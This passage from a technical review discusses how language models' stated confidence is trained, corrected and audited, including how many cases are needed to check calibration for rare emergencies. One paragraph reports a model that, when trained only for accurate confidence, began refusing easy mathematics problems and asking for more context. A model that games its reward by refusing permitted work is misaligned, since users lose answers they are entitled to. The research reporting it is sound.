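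Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, extended this idea by asking for confidence twice. Their training has five steps:

1. The model reads a mathematics problem and states its chance of solving it.
2. It works through the problem, gives an answer and states its confidence in that answer.
3. It repeats the first two steps several times on the same problem, and a program marks every answer.
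4. The program compares the first confidence with the share of all attempts that were right, and the second confidence with the mark for that one attempt.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward for one attempt is

$$R = y + f + \bigl[1-(c_1-\hat{p})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(c_2-y)^2\bigr]$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two confidences, $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that were right, and $f$ is 1 if the reply has the required format. Suppose six attempts out of eight are right, so $\hat{p}$ is 0.75. An attempt that starts at 80% and ends with a wrong answer at 95% earns 0 + 1 + 0.998 + 0.098, or about 2.10. If it had ended with the same wrong answer at 30%, it would have earned about 2.91. A right answer at 95% earns about 4.00.

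The $y$ term matters because a model can be well calibrated without being useful. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a related method, CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before it answers. In one experiment, they trained a model first for correct answers and then for accurate confidence alone. Its replies became much shorter, and it began to refuse easy problems. When asked for the value of $x$ that would make two given vectors parallel, it stated 0.3% confidence and asked for more context. The low confidence was accurate because a refusal is never the right answer.

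Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used a method that needs only one attempt per question. It reads the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible confidence figure $i$ from 0 to 100, and applies the penalty

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the model had a 70% chance of stating "90" and a 30% chance of stating "50", and its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. The average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right.

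A good reward may still fail to teach a model to state low figures. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three reasoning models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of their answers came with a confidence below 50%. Reward-based training learns only from the figures the model happens to state. Wang and colleagues show that the push on figure $i$ is

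$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the chance that the model states it, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average expected reward over all figures. With the same advantage over the average, a figure that the model states 1% of the time gets a tenth of the push of one it states 10% of the time. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage, in which the model learns from equal numbers of examples at each confidence level.

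### How far the training carries over

In most cases, calibration does not collapse when these models are given new kinds of question. Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on similar problems and on three other sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia), and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). The table compares the models before and after confidence training, using the confidence they stated after answering.

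| | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| **30 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
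| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

The larger model's gains carried over almost completely to the science questions in GPQA, although it had received no confidence training on science. Its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA, compared with 0.022 on mathematics. The smaller model's ECE on GPQA also fell substantially, but its AUROC did not change. Training had lowered its confidence to about the right level without making it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

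The word "collapse" comes closest to being fair on SimpleQA, which Finlay and colleagues describe as a more extreme shift. If the smaller model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence fell from about 77% to 35%, a large improvement, but only 5% of its answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.163, while a model that stated 5% confidence every time would have scored 0.048. The larger model was even worse calibrated. One rival method gave the larger model a slightly lower ECE (0.374) but also a lower AUROC (0.599).

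Wang and colleagues found a steadier weakening. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| Extra stage, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

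Training improved the model's calibration on questions outside mathematics, though it remained worse than on mathematics. Most of RLCR's improvement in ECE carried over to these questions (0.157 of 0.199), but only about a third of its improvement in AUROC did (0.037 of 0.105). Training seems to teach a model to state lower confidence in general more easily than to recognise its errors in a new subject. The extra stage without RLCR cut the ECE on other questions to 0.255 but lowered the AUROC to 0.612, below its value before any training. C3RL, one of the five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tested, did not improve calibration on other questions (0.480 after training, against 0.469 before).

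ConfTuner's results depend heavily on the question set and the model. Li and colleagues used it to train models on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE then fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia, as low as its ECE on multi-step questions. On questions that need an unstated strategy, it fell only from 0.147 to 0.139. A Qwen model's ECE on grade-school arithmetic stayed at 0.13.

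In the CoCA experiments, calibration failed most clearly in a probe that Li and colleagues fitted to a 7-billion-parameter model's activity on mathematics questions. The probe's ECE was 0.12 on mathematics and 0.71 on programming tasks. The model got 77% of the programming tasks right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.23 of that error. The rest has to be underconfidence, which means the probe gave very low scores to many correct programs. The CoCA-trained model had an ECE of 0.16 on the same kind of task. Replacing the stated confidence with a probe's estimate in an onboard system could therefore make calibration much worse. A crew also could not correct for unfamiliar cases by subtracting a fixed margin from the displayed figure, because the error can go in either direction.

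Tests on familiar questions may not reveal which training method will work better on unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the first confidence had to match the mark for one attempt and the second had to match the share of attempts that were right. On mathematics, this barely changed the smaller model's calibration, with an ECE of 0.024 swapped and 0.028 unswapped. On SimpleQA, swapping made calibration much worse, with an ECE of 0.529 against 0.296. The CoCA researchers saw something similar when they applied both rewards to the whole reply instead of rewarding the confidence and the answer separately. The AUROC was about the same on mathematics, at 0.74 against 0.73 with separate rewards, but much lower on programming, at 0.52 against 0.74.

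### Repairing confidence after training

Retraining is expensive, so engineers often leave the model alone and correct its confidence figures afterwards. The standard correction for token confidence is *temperature scaling*. If the model gives option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the corrected probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where engineers choose the temperature $\tau$ to fit a set of marked answers. With two options and $\tau = 2$, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that a temperature that fits one set of questions often does not suit another. The "sure" example shows why: the correct reading of the same signal depends on how often the model is right on that kind of question.

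A newer method needs no marked answers. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) ask the model each of several hundred questions twice and record only whether the two answers agree. They then fit a rising curve that converts a score, such as token confidence, into the expected rate of agreement. In use, the model answers each question once, and the curve converts that answer's score into a confidence estimate. In their more robust version, the score comes from a simple formula that predicts agreement from the model's activations.

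When the new questions resembled those used to fit the curve, this version had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on science and trivia. The researchers then fitted the curve on one set of questions and tested it on another.

| Kind of shift | Stated confidence | Agreement method |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages (mathematics) | 0.175 | 0.076 |
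| Between two sets of mathematics problems | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| Between sets of science and trivia questions | 0.398 | 0.157 |

The error roughly doubled on mathematics and rose by a third on science and trivia, but it stayed well below the error of the models' stated confidence. The language result is encouraging for an international crew. When the mathematics problems changed, the simpler version, which corrects token confidence directly, had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of uncorrected token confidence.

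Zollo and colleagues also show what the method leaves open. Among answers given at confidence $c$, let $A$ be the share that are right and $S$ the average rate at which a repeat would agree. Then

$$|A-c| \le |S-c| + |A-S|$$

Their mathematical guarantee applies only to the first term on the right, and only if the new questions come from the same distribution as those used to fit the curve. The second term is large whenever a model repeats the same mistake.

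### What rescaling cannot fix

Temperature scaling and the agreement curve both change what a confidence figure means, but neither can separate two answers that started with the same figure. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. In every wrong answer, the model has confused minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error.

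They split the mean squared error of a rescaled confidence into three parts:

$$\text{error} = N + I + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2\bigr]$$

$N$ is the part of the error that nobody could predict. $I$ is the part that somebody could predict from the questions and answers but not from the confidence score $P$. The last term is the average squared gap between the rescaled confidence $\tau(P)$ and the true accuracy $q(P)$ at that score. Rescaling can reduce only this term. If the model in the example had originally stated 90% every time, its error would have been 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Changing every 90% to 80% lowers the error to 0.16, all of which is $I$.

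A hidden subgroup like this becomes more dangerous when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a fifth of the questions in the original test involved converting units of time, and the model got exactly those wrong. During an emergency that requires drug infusions, three-fifths of a medical officer's questions might involve such conversions. The model would still state 80% confidence every time, but only 40% of its answers would be right. No calibration check on the original test could have revealed this risk, because the model was perfectly calibrated there.

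Dey and colleagues' repair method fits the correction to questions of the new kind without needing the correct answers. A probe trained on marked questions of the old kind estimates how likely each new answer is to be right. The method then converts confidence scores to probabilities using the rising curve that best matches those estimates. They tested it on token-based scores from two 3-billion-parameter models under shifts in difficulty, task and subject. Mean squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than with a correction fitted to the old questions. Using the probe's estimates directly worked even better in all six comparisons, because the probe can separate answers that share a score.

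When the mathematics problems got harder, the repair helped a Llama model overall but made it worse on pre-algebra, and it brought no clear gain for a Qwen model. A lower squared error also did not guarantee better decisions. One rule accepted answers with at least 90% confidence and sent the rest for checking. Under this rule, the repair cut the Qwen model's share of accepted answers from 73% to zero because it lowered the model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. On a spacecraft, a change that small could send every answer to a medical officer who has no time to check them.

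### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence figure, and it guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. It needs a set of past cases with known answers. Suppose a model has estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis in 99 past cases. For each case, engineers compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so the score is high when that probability was low. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold.

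If the threshold is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a crew member with estimates of 70% for appendicitis, 20% for a kidney stone and 6% for a bowel obstruction, the list would contain appendicitis and a kidney stone. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls within the first 90 places is therefore at least 90%, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce long lists.

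The guarantee holds on average over all the cases that source might produce. Like a good overall ECE, it can hide poor results for rare conditions.

The argument also fails when the new case comes from a different source than the cases used to set the threshold. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on 17 exam subjects, setting thresholds on one subject and testing them on another for all 272 ordered pairs. For every model, there were some pairs where the lists contained the right answer well under 90% of the time. For several models, the lists contained it less than 90% of the time in more than half of the pairs.

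Their remedy gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. It brought the share closer to 90%, with the largest improvements where the standard method had fallen furthest short, but it made the lists somewhat longer. They warn that the lists may get longer still under a severe shift. In the extreme, the weighting produces a list of every possible answer, which meets the guarantee but is useless to the user. The method also needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not the answers.

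Changing how a model runs can void the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the trained model and the questions fixed but varied settings including the randomness of the model's output and its quantization, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight models and 12 configurations, they found that tests in which these settings stay the same can substantially overstate how often the lists contain the right answer in use. Engineers who set a threshold on the ground and then compressed the model to fit a spacecraft's computer would have to set the threshold again.

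Other AI systems can have a similar effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that when a model saw other AI agents unanimously give a wrong answer, the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. On some low-confidence questions, the share fell from 87% to 47%, while the average that an operator would monitor stayed at 76%. A crew that asked several onboard models to confer could have this problem without noticing.

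Rudner and Toner add that the method's assumption fails in all the applications where people most want a better measure of uncertainty, and that the failure is often impossible to detect. A rare emergency is one such application, so "90% guaranteed" on a crew's screen would describe only the past cases.

### From new questions to new emergencies

Nearly all of these experiments create a shift by moving from one set of exam or trivia questions to another. The new questions weren't used in the confidence training or the correction, but the model may have read about the same facts in its first stage of training. In a novel emergency, the fault or illness may be missing from everything the model has read. SimpleQA is probably the closest of these tests to that situation, because the models lacked most of the knowledge it requires, and the largest errors after confidence training were on its questions.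 But those questions are clearly worded and have known answers, while a crew in an emergency might have to describe a situation they have misunderstood, using readings from a damaged sensor.

Some of the best results on unfamiliar cases also depend on having many examples of the new situation. Dey and colleagues used 500 unlabeled questions of the new kind, and Lin and colleagues' method compares a batch of new questions with the old ones. A hospital that receives patients from a new region could collect such a batch in a few weeks, but a crew in an unprecedented emergency has only one case.

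## How many cases it takes to check calibration, and why rare events fall short

Suppose an onboard model has advised crews in ten emergencies of one kind and been right every time. Its observed error rate is zero, but ten cases are too few to show that its true error rate is close to zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites reliability engineers who consider an estimate of zero inadequate for cautious decisions, and researchers in emergency medicine who recommend calculating an upper limit on the true rate.

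If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the cases are independent, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $-\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. For ten cases the exact limit is 26%, so a model that got all ten right could still be wrong about one time in four. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three and use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

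The same formula gives the number of right answers in a row that would show, at the 95% level, that the error rate is below $\varepsilon$:

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

At the 95% confidence level, it takes 29 correct answers in a row to show that a model's accuracy is above 90%, 59 to show that it is above 95%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%. If one answer is wrong, showing that accuracy is above 95% takes 93 cases instead of 59.

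A good model can easily fail such a test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that when an event's true rate is 0.5%, a run of 299 cases has about a 22% chance of containing no event. A model with 99.5% accuracy would therefore fail the 99% test more than three times out of four.

### Years of waiting

The table converts these numbers into waiting times. The frequencies are invented for illustration, and each is for one kind of emergency across all of the model's users.

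| Emergencies of this kind | 29 cases (above 90%) | 59 cases (above 95%) | 299 cases (above 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 7 months | 14 months | 6 years |
| One a month | 2.4 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| One a year | 29 years | 59 years | 299 years |
| One every five years | 145 years | 295 years | 1,495 years |

A large hospital network could check a model's calibration on a condition that its doctors see every week. An airline could not do the same for a fault that occurs in its fleet once in five years, and a Mars crew may be the first people to face a particular problem.

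The waiting times also assume that the model stays the same. Developers release new models every few months, and an old model's record is evidence about its successor only if the two make similar mistakes. Even with one emergency a month, most models would be out of date before anyone had collected 59 cases.

### Why calibration takes more cases than accuracy

Accuracy is one number, so every case helps to estimate it. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, and a case in which the model stated 90% is almost no help in estimating how often it is right when it states 60%.

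Suppose engineers want to know the accuracy at one confidence level to within five percentage points either way. With true accuracy $p$ at that level, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

cases. This comes to 139 cases at 90%, 246 at 80%, 323 at 70%, 369 at 60% and 385 at 50%, for a total of 1,462. If the model used the five levels equally often, its overall accuracy would be 70%, and engineers could measure that to within five points using only 323 cases.

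Real models do not state all confidence levels equally often. If a model stated 50% in only one case out of twenty, engineers would have to collect about 7,700 cases to get 385 at that level. Someone who only wanted to know how often the model is right when it states 90% would still need 139 cases at that level.

Medical statisticians have worked out similar numbers for *clinical prediction models*, formulas that estimate a patient's risk of an outcome. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. They made the model perfectly calibrated and gave each study 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A hospital that ran one such study could easily conclude that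 a well-calibrated model was badly overconfident.

They then calculated how many patients a study of this model would need to estimate each measure precisely. It would need 347 for AUROC, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, and 949 for the *calibration slope*, which shows whether observed risks rise as steeply as predicted ones. Even with 949 patients, the observed risk at a given prediction still varied by 5 to 15 points between simulated studies.

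In that example, 43% of patients had the outcome. Rarer outcomes require far more patients. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) considered a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves, which they expected in 1.8% of patients. They calculated a minimum of 9,835 patients, of whom only 177 would have a failure. The calibration slope again determined the minimum. They add that a study would need still more patients to measure calibration precisely within a narrow range of predictions, such as risks below 20%.

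When checking a language model's stated confidence, the outcome is whether the answer is right. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, checking its calibration is difficult in much the same way as for the heart valves, because nearly all the information about its overconfidence comes from a few wrong answers.

### The Verification Tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, shows how the difficulty depends on a model's error rate. An auditor has $m$ cases, and for each one knows the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. The auditor wants to estimate the expected calibration error (ECE). At confidence $p$, the calibration gap is

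$$\Delta(p) = \eta(p) - p$$

where $\eta(p)$ is the model's true accuracy when its confidence is $p$. If the model is right 70% of the time at 90% confidence, the gap there is −0.2.

Wang assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, at a rate limited by a constant $L$. With $L = 1$, the gap can differ by at most ten points between 80% and 90% confidence. Without such a limit, cases at 80% could not be used to estimate the gap at 81%, and no finite sample would be enough to check calibration.

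Wang proves that even the best method has a typical error, in the worst case that the assumptions allow, of about

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate. The result leaves out a constant factor, and the proof that no method can do better has a small logarithmic gap.

The cube root comes from a trade-off in the number of bins. With $B$ bins, each bin covers a range of confidence $1/B$ wide, and averaging over that range can hide variation in the gap of up to $L/B$. Adding bins reduces this error but leaves fewer cases in each bin, so the error from chance, about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$, grows. The two errors are equal when $B = (L^2 m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, and substituting this into $L/B$ gives the formula.

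Suppose a model has advised in 20 emergencies and $L$ is 1. If it is right 90% of the time, the formula gives five bins, averaging four cases each. The table shows the typical error for different levels of accuracy. Its last column gives the number of cases, $L/\varepsilon^2$, at which that error shrinks to the model's own error rate.

| Model's accuracy | Expected wrong answers in 20 | Typical error in the estimated ECE | Cases to match the error rate |
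|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.29 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.22 | 25 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.17 | 100 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.14 | 400 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 10,000 |

These figures are rough because of the missing constant. For the model with 90% accuracy, a measured ECE of 0.10 would be compatible with both perfect calibration and a true ECE of 0.27. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 would take about 800 emergencies.

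The values in the third column fall as accuracy rises, so the estimate gets better in absolute terms. But better models are "harder to audit", as Wang puts it, in the sense that a model that is wrong 1% of the time needs a much finer check. For such a model, a gap of a few percentage points could mean that it makes several times as many errors as its confidence implies.

The paper also identifies a threshold where $m \times \varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong answers in the sample, is about 1. Below this threshold, no method can reliably detect a gap between confidence and accuracy as large as the error rate. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 20 emergencies. If its true accuracy is 95%, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. If its true accuracy is 90%, it makes errors twice as often as its stated confidence implies. It still has a 12% chance of getting all 20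 right, so a crew that saw 20 right answers could not tell whether the stated confidence was accurate.

Much larger gaps between stated confidence and accuracy take fewer cases to detect. Suppose a model states 90% every time, and its users decide to distrust it if it gets 14 or fewer of 20 cases right. A well-calibrated model would fail this test only 1% of the time, while a model with 50% accuracy would fail it 98% of the time. Twenty emergencies are therefore enough to detect a model that is right only half the time. But passing the test doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because a model with 80% accuracy would also pass 80% of the time.

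Sometimes far fewer cases would be enough. The open-weight model that was right in 4.3% of ultra-rare diseases probably stated about 80% confidence on average. If 80% were accurate, the chance of three wrong answers in a row would be only 0.8%, so doctors who saw the model get three patients wrong in a row would have had good reason to distrust it.

### Checking without true answers

Wang proves that no method can be guaranteed to estimate calibration without the true answers, whether the model judges itself or a second model does, so there is no sure way to avoid waiting for those answers. Consider two possible worlds in which a model gives the same answers to the same questions, always with 90% confidence. In one, 90% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0. In the other, all of them are wrong, so the ECE is 0.9. A method without the true answers has identical data in both worlds and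 must return the same estimate, so it is off by at least 0.45 in at least one of them. Asking more questions or using a better judge does not help.

Wang describes this in the abstract as "exactly zero information about calibration", but the theorem is a worst-case bound that covers every possible relationship between confidence and accuracy, including a model that is wrong every time it is confident. If users had good reason to believe the gap was at most ten points, the same argument would guarantee an error of only five points.

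Real models also tend to have some regularity that a label-free method can use. For example, Zollo and colleagues' agreement method worked well on familiar mathematics problems because answers that a model repeats are often right. The theorem implies that nobody can confirm that this regularity holds in a new kind of emergency without knowing the true answers for at least some cases of that kind.

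Wang's supporting experiments are weaker than the proof. They tested whether confidence predicts the size of the calibration gap, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But some seem to have been calculated from as few as three groups of answers, and so few groups would rarely produce a significant result even if a relationship existed.

### Earlier limits on testing life-critical software

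Software engineers faced the same shortage of evidence in the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

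Engineers hoped to shorten the testing by recording how failures became rarer as they fixed bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed for each program to meet its target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Using several programs and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem either, because programmers make similar mistakes. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers have to observe the voting system for as long as they would have to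 observe a single program. The same objection applies to a crew that asks three language models and trusts a unanimous answer, since all three may have learned from the same texts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation should lead people to believe. For someone who starts with no knowledge of a system, 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000. They also give the expected chance of success after $n$ successes in $n$ trials, if every success rate $p$ seemed equally likely beforehand:

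$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten right answers, the estimated chance that the next one is right is 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of error, which is consistent with the 26% upper limit because the 8% is an average over all possible error rates, while the 26% is the highest plausible rate.

A person with strong prior reasons to trust the system can reach a higher figure, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this figure then comes almost entirely from the prior belief. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system will probably run for a million hours must already believe roughly that before the test begins. For a language model, the prior belief would come from its record on ordinary cases, and the accuracy figures for ultra-rare diseases show that such a record can be badly misleading.

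An emergency adviser could be very valuable to a crew without a failure rate as low as one in a billion, if it was right 95% of the time and the crew knew that. Checking for 95% accuracy could take as few as 59 cases, which is far less than a million years of testing. But software engineers could run their systems continuously, while an emergency adviser adds to its record only when something goes wrong.

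Later standards have not removed the limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on a claim of ultra-high reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

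### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these calculations assume that somebody eventually learns whether each answer was right. In an emergency, following the advice can make this impossible. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that an engine will fail within the hour and therefore recommends shutting it down. The crew shuts it down and lands safely, so nobody learns whether the engine would have failed.

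Some answers can still be checked afterwards. Mechanics may find a cracked turbine blade, and a surgeon may find an inflamed appendix. But if the medical officer treats suspected appendicitis with antibiotics and the patient recovers, the recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis. The drugs may have cured an infection, or a kidney stone may have passed without help.

Counting every good outcome as a right answer makes a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 60 diagnoses and 42 are right, so its accuracy is 70%. All 42 of those patients recover after treatment. Half of the 18 patients with a wrong diagnosis also recover, because their illness would have passed anyway. Counting all 51 recoveries as right answers puts the model's accuracy at 85%, so it appears overconfident by 5 points when it is overconfident by 20.

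Adding cases does not solve this. Riley and colleagues advise researchers who expect to lose data on 5% of patients to recruit 999 instead of 949. The extra patients replace those who dropped out, but they can't show what would have happened under an option that nobody tried. Which results are missing also depends on the model's stated confidence. People are more likely to act at once on "95% sure" and to order another test after "60% sure", so the high-confidence answers, which matter most, may be checked least.

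Engineers could reduce the problem by recording the model's answers without showing them to the crew, so the advice can't affect which tests people order or what they do. But the crew's own decisions would still hide some outcomes, and withholding advice in a real emergency may be hard to justify if people think it would help.

### Substitutes for waiting

An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test needs fewer cases. In Wang's method, the auditor uses half of the cases to find whether confidence is too high or too low at each level, and the other half to measure by how much. The typical error falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which no longer depends on $L$. For a model with 90% accuracy, reaching an error of 0.05 would take about 40 cases instead of 800, again ignoring constants. On MMLU, the errors for three models were all below 0.01 after 2,000 chosen questions.

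This assumes that the auditor has a large store of relevant cases and can get the true answer to any of them. A hospital could do this if it had 5,000 old scans and could pay specialists to review 200 of them. But an auditor can't arrange for an emergency to happen in which the model will state 70% confidence.

**Simulated emergencies.** Butler and Finelli were pessimistic about testing, except for systems that rarely receive inputs in use and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs an expected 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. They saw little use for this exception in flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. A language model that a crew consults only in emergencies is much closer to it, since engineers could run thousands of written cases in a day.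 The engineers would also need the right answer to every case, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers can take longer than running the tests.

Simulated cases can be used to check calibration only if the model's accuracy at each confidence level is the same in them as in real cases. Littlewood and Strigini write that software test cases must likewise be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers had no way to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Simulations also include only the causes of emergencies that their writers thought of. Suppose a model gets 299 simulated cases right, which puts an upper bound of 1% on its error rate in such cases. If one real emergency in ten has a cause that no simulation included, the model could be wrong in all of those, so the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%,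 or about 11%. Trials with crews in simulators are more realistic, but they also leave out causes that nobody thought of.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs an AI system on one task after another and calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Developers can check this limit as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough. The 3/n limit can't be used this way, because if testers restart the count after every error, even a mediocre model will eventually get 59 answers right in a row.

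The method assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way. Even then, it limits only the average chance of a new failure across the whole mix. If emergencies make up one use in a thousand, a model could fail in a new way in every emergency, and the chance of a new failure on the next task would still be only 0.1%.

An operator with six cases each of ten different emergencies could pool them. If the model got all 60 right, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 5%, compared with 39% for the six cases of any one kind. The pooled limit applies to each kind only if the model is about equally reliable on all of them. Otherwise, good results on nine kinds can hide poor reliability on the tenth.

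Engineers would therefore need a way to judge which emergencies are similar enough to combine. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for software, and asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls. Similarity is harder to judge for a language model, because two emergencies that look alike to a pilot may differ greatly in how much its training data covers them.

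**Near misses.** Incidents that almost became emergencies are more common than emergencies and often leave good records. If an emergency happened once every five years and there were 30 near misses for each one (another invented figure), an operator would collect 59 near misses in about ten years instead of waiting 295 years for 59 emergencies.

Using near misses assumes that the model's confidence is as accurate in them as in emergencies. But an incident often stays a near miss because somebody recognised the cause early or the fault was simple. Near misses would therefore include too many easy cases, and the hard-easy effect would make the model look less overconfident than it would be in an emergency. Investigators could partly correct for this by giving the model only what the crew knew in the first few minutes, before anyone had worked out the cause.

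## How clinicians and other people use a stated confidence

Operators may be unable to check a model's calibration in a rare emergency, but the crew will still see its stated confidence and have to decide what to do about it. People who misread that number may not benefit from good calibration, though poor calibration does less harm if they can tell that it is poor. Most experiments on how people use stated confidence tested members of the public on ordinary questions, and only some showed them confidence stated by a language model.

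### What readers take from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answered questions from multiple-choice exams and trivia quizzes. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but no confidence figure.

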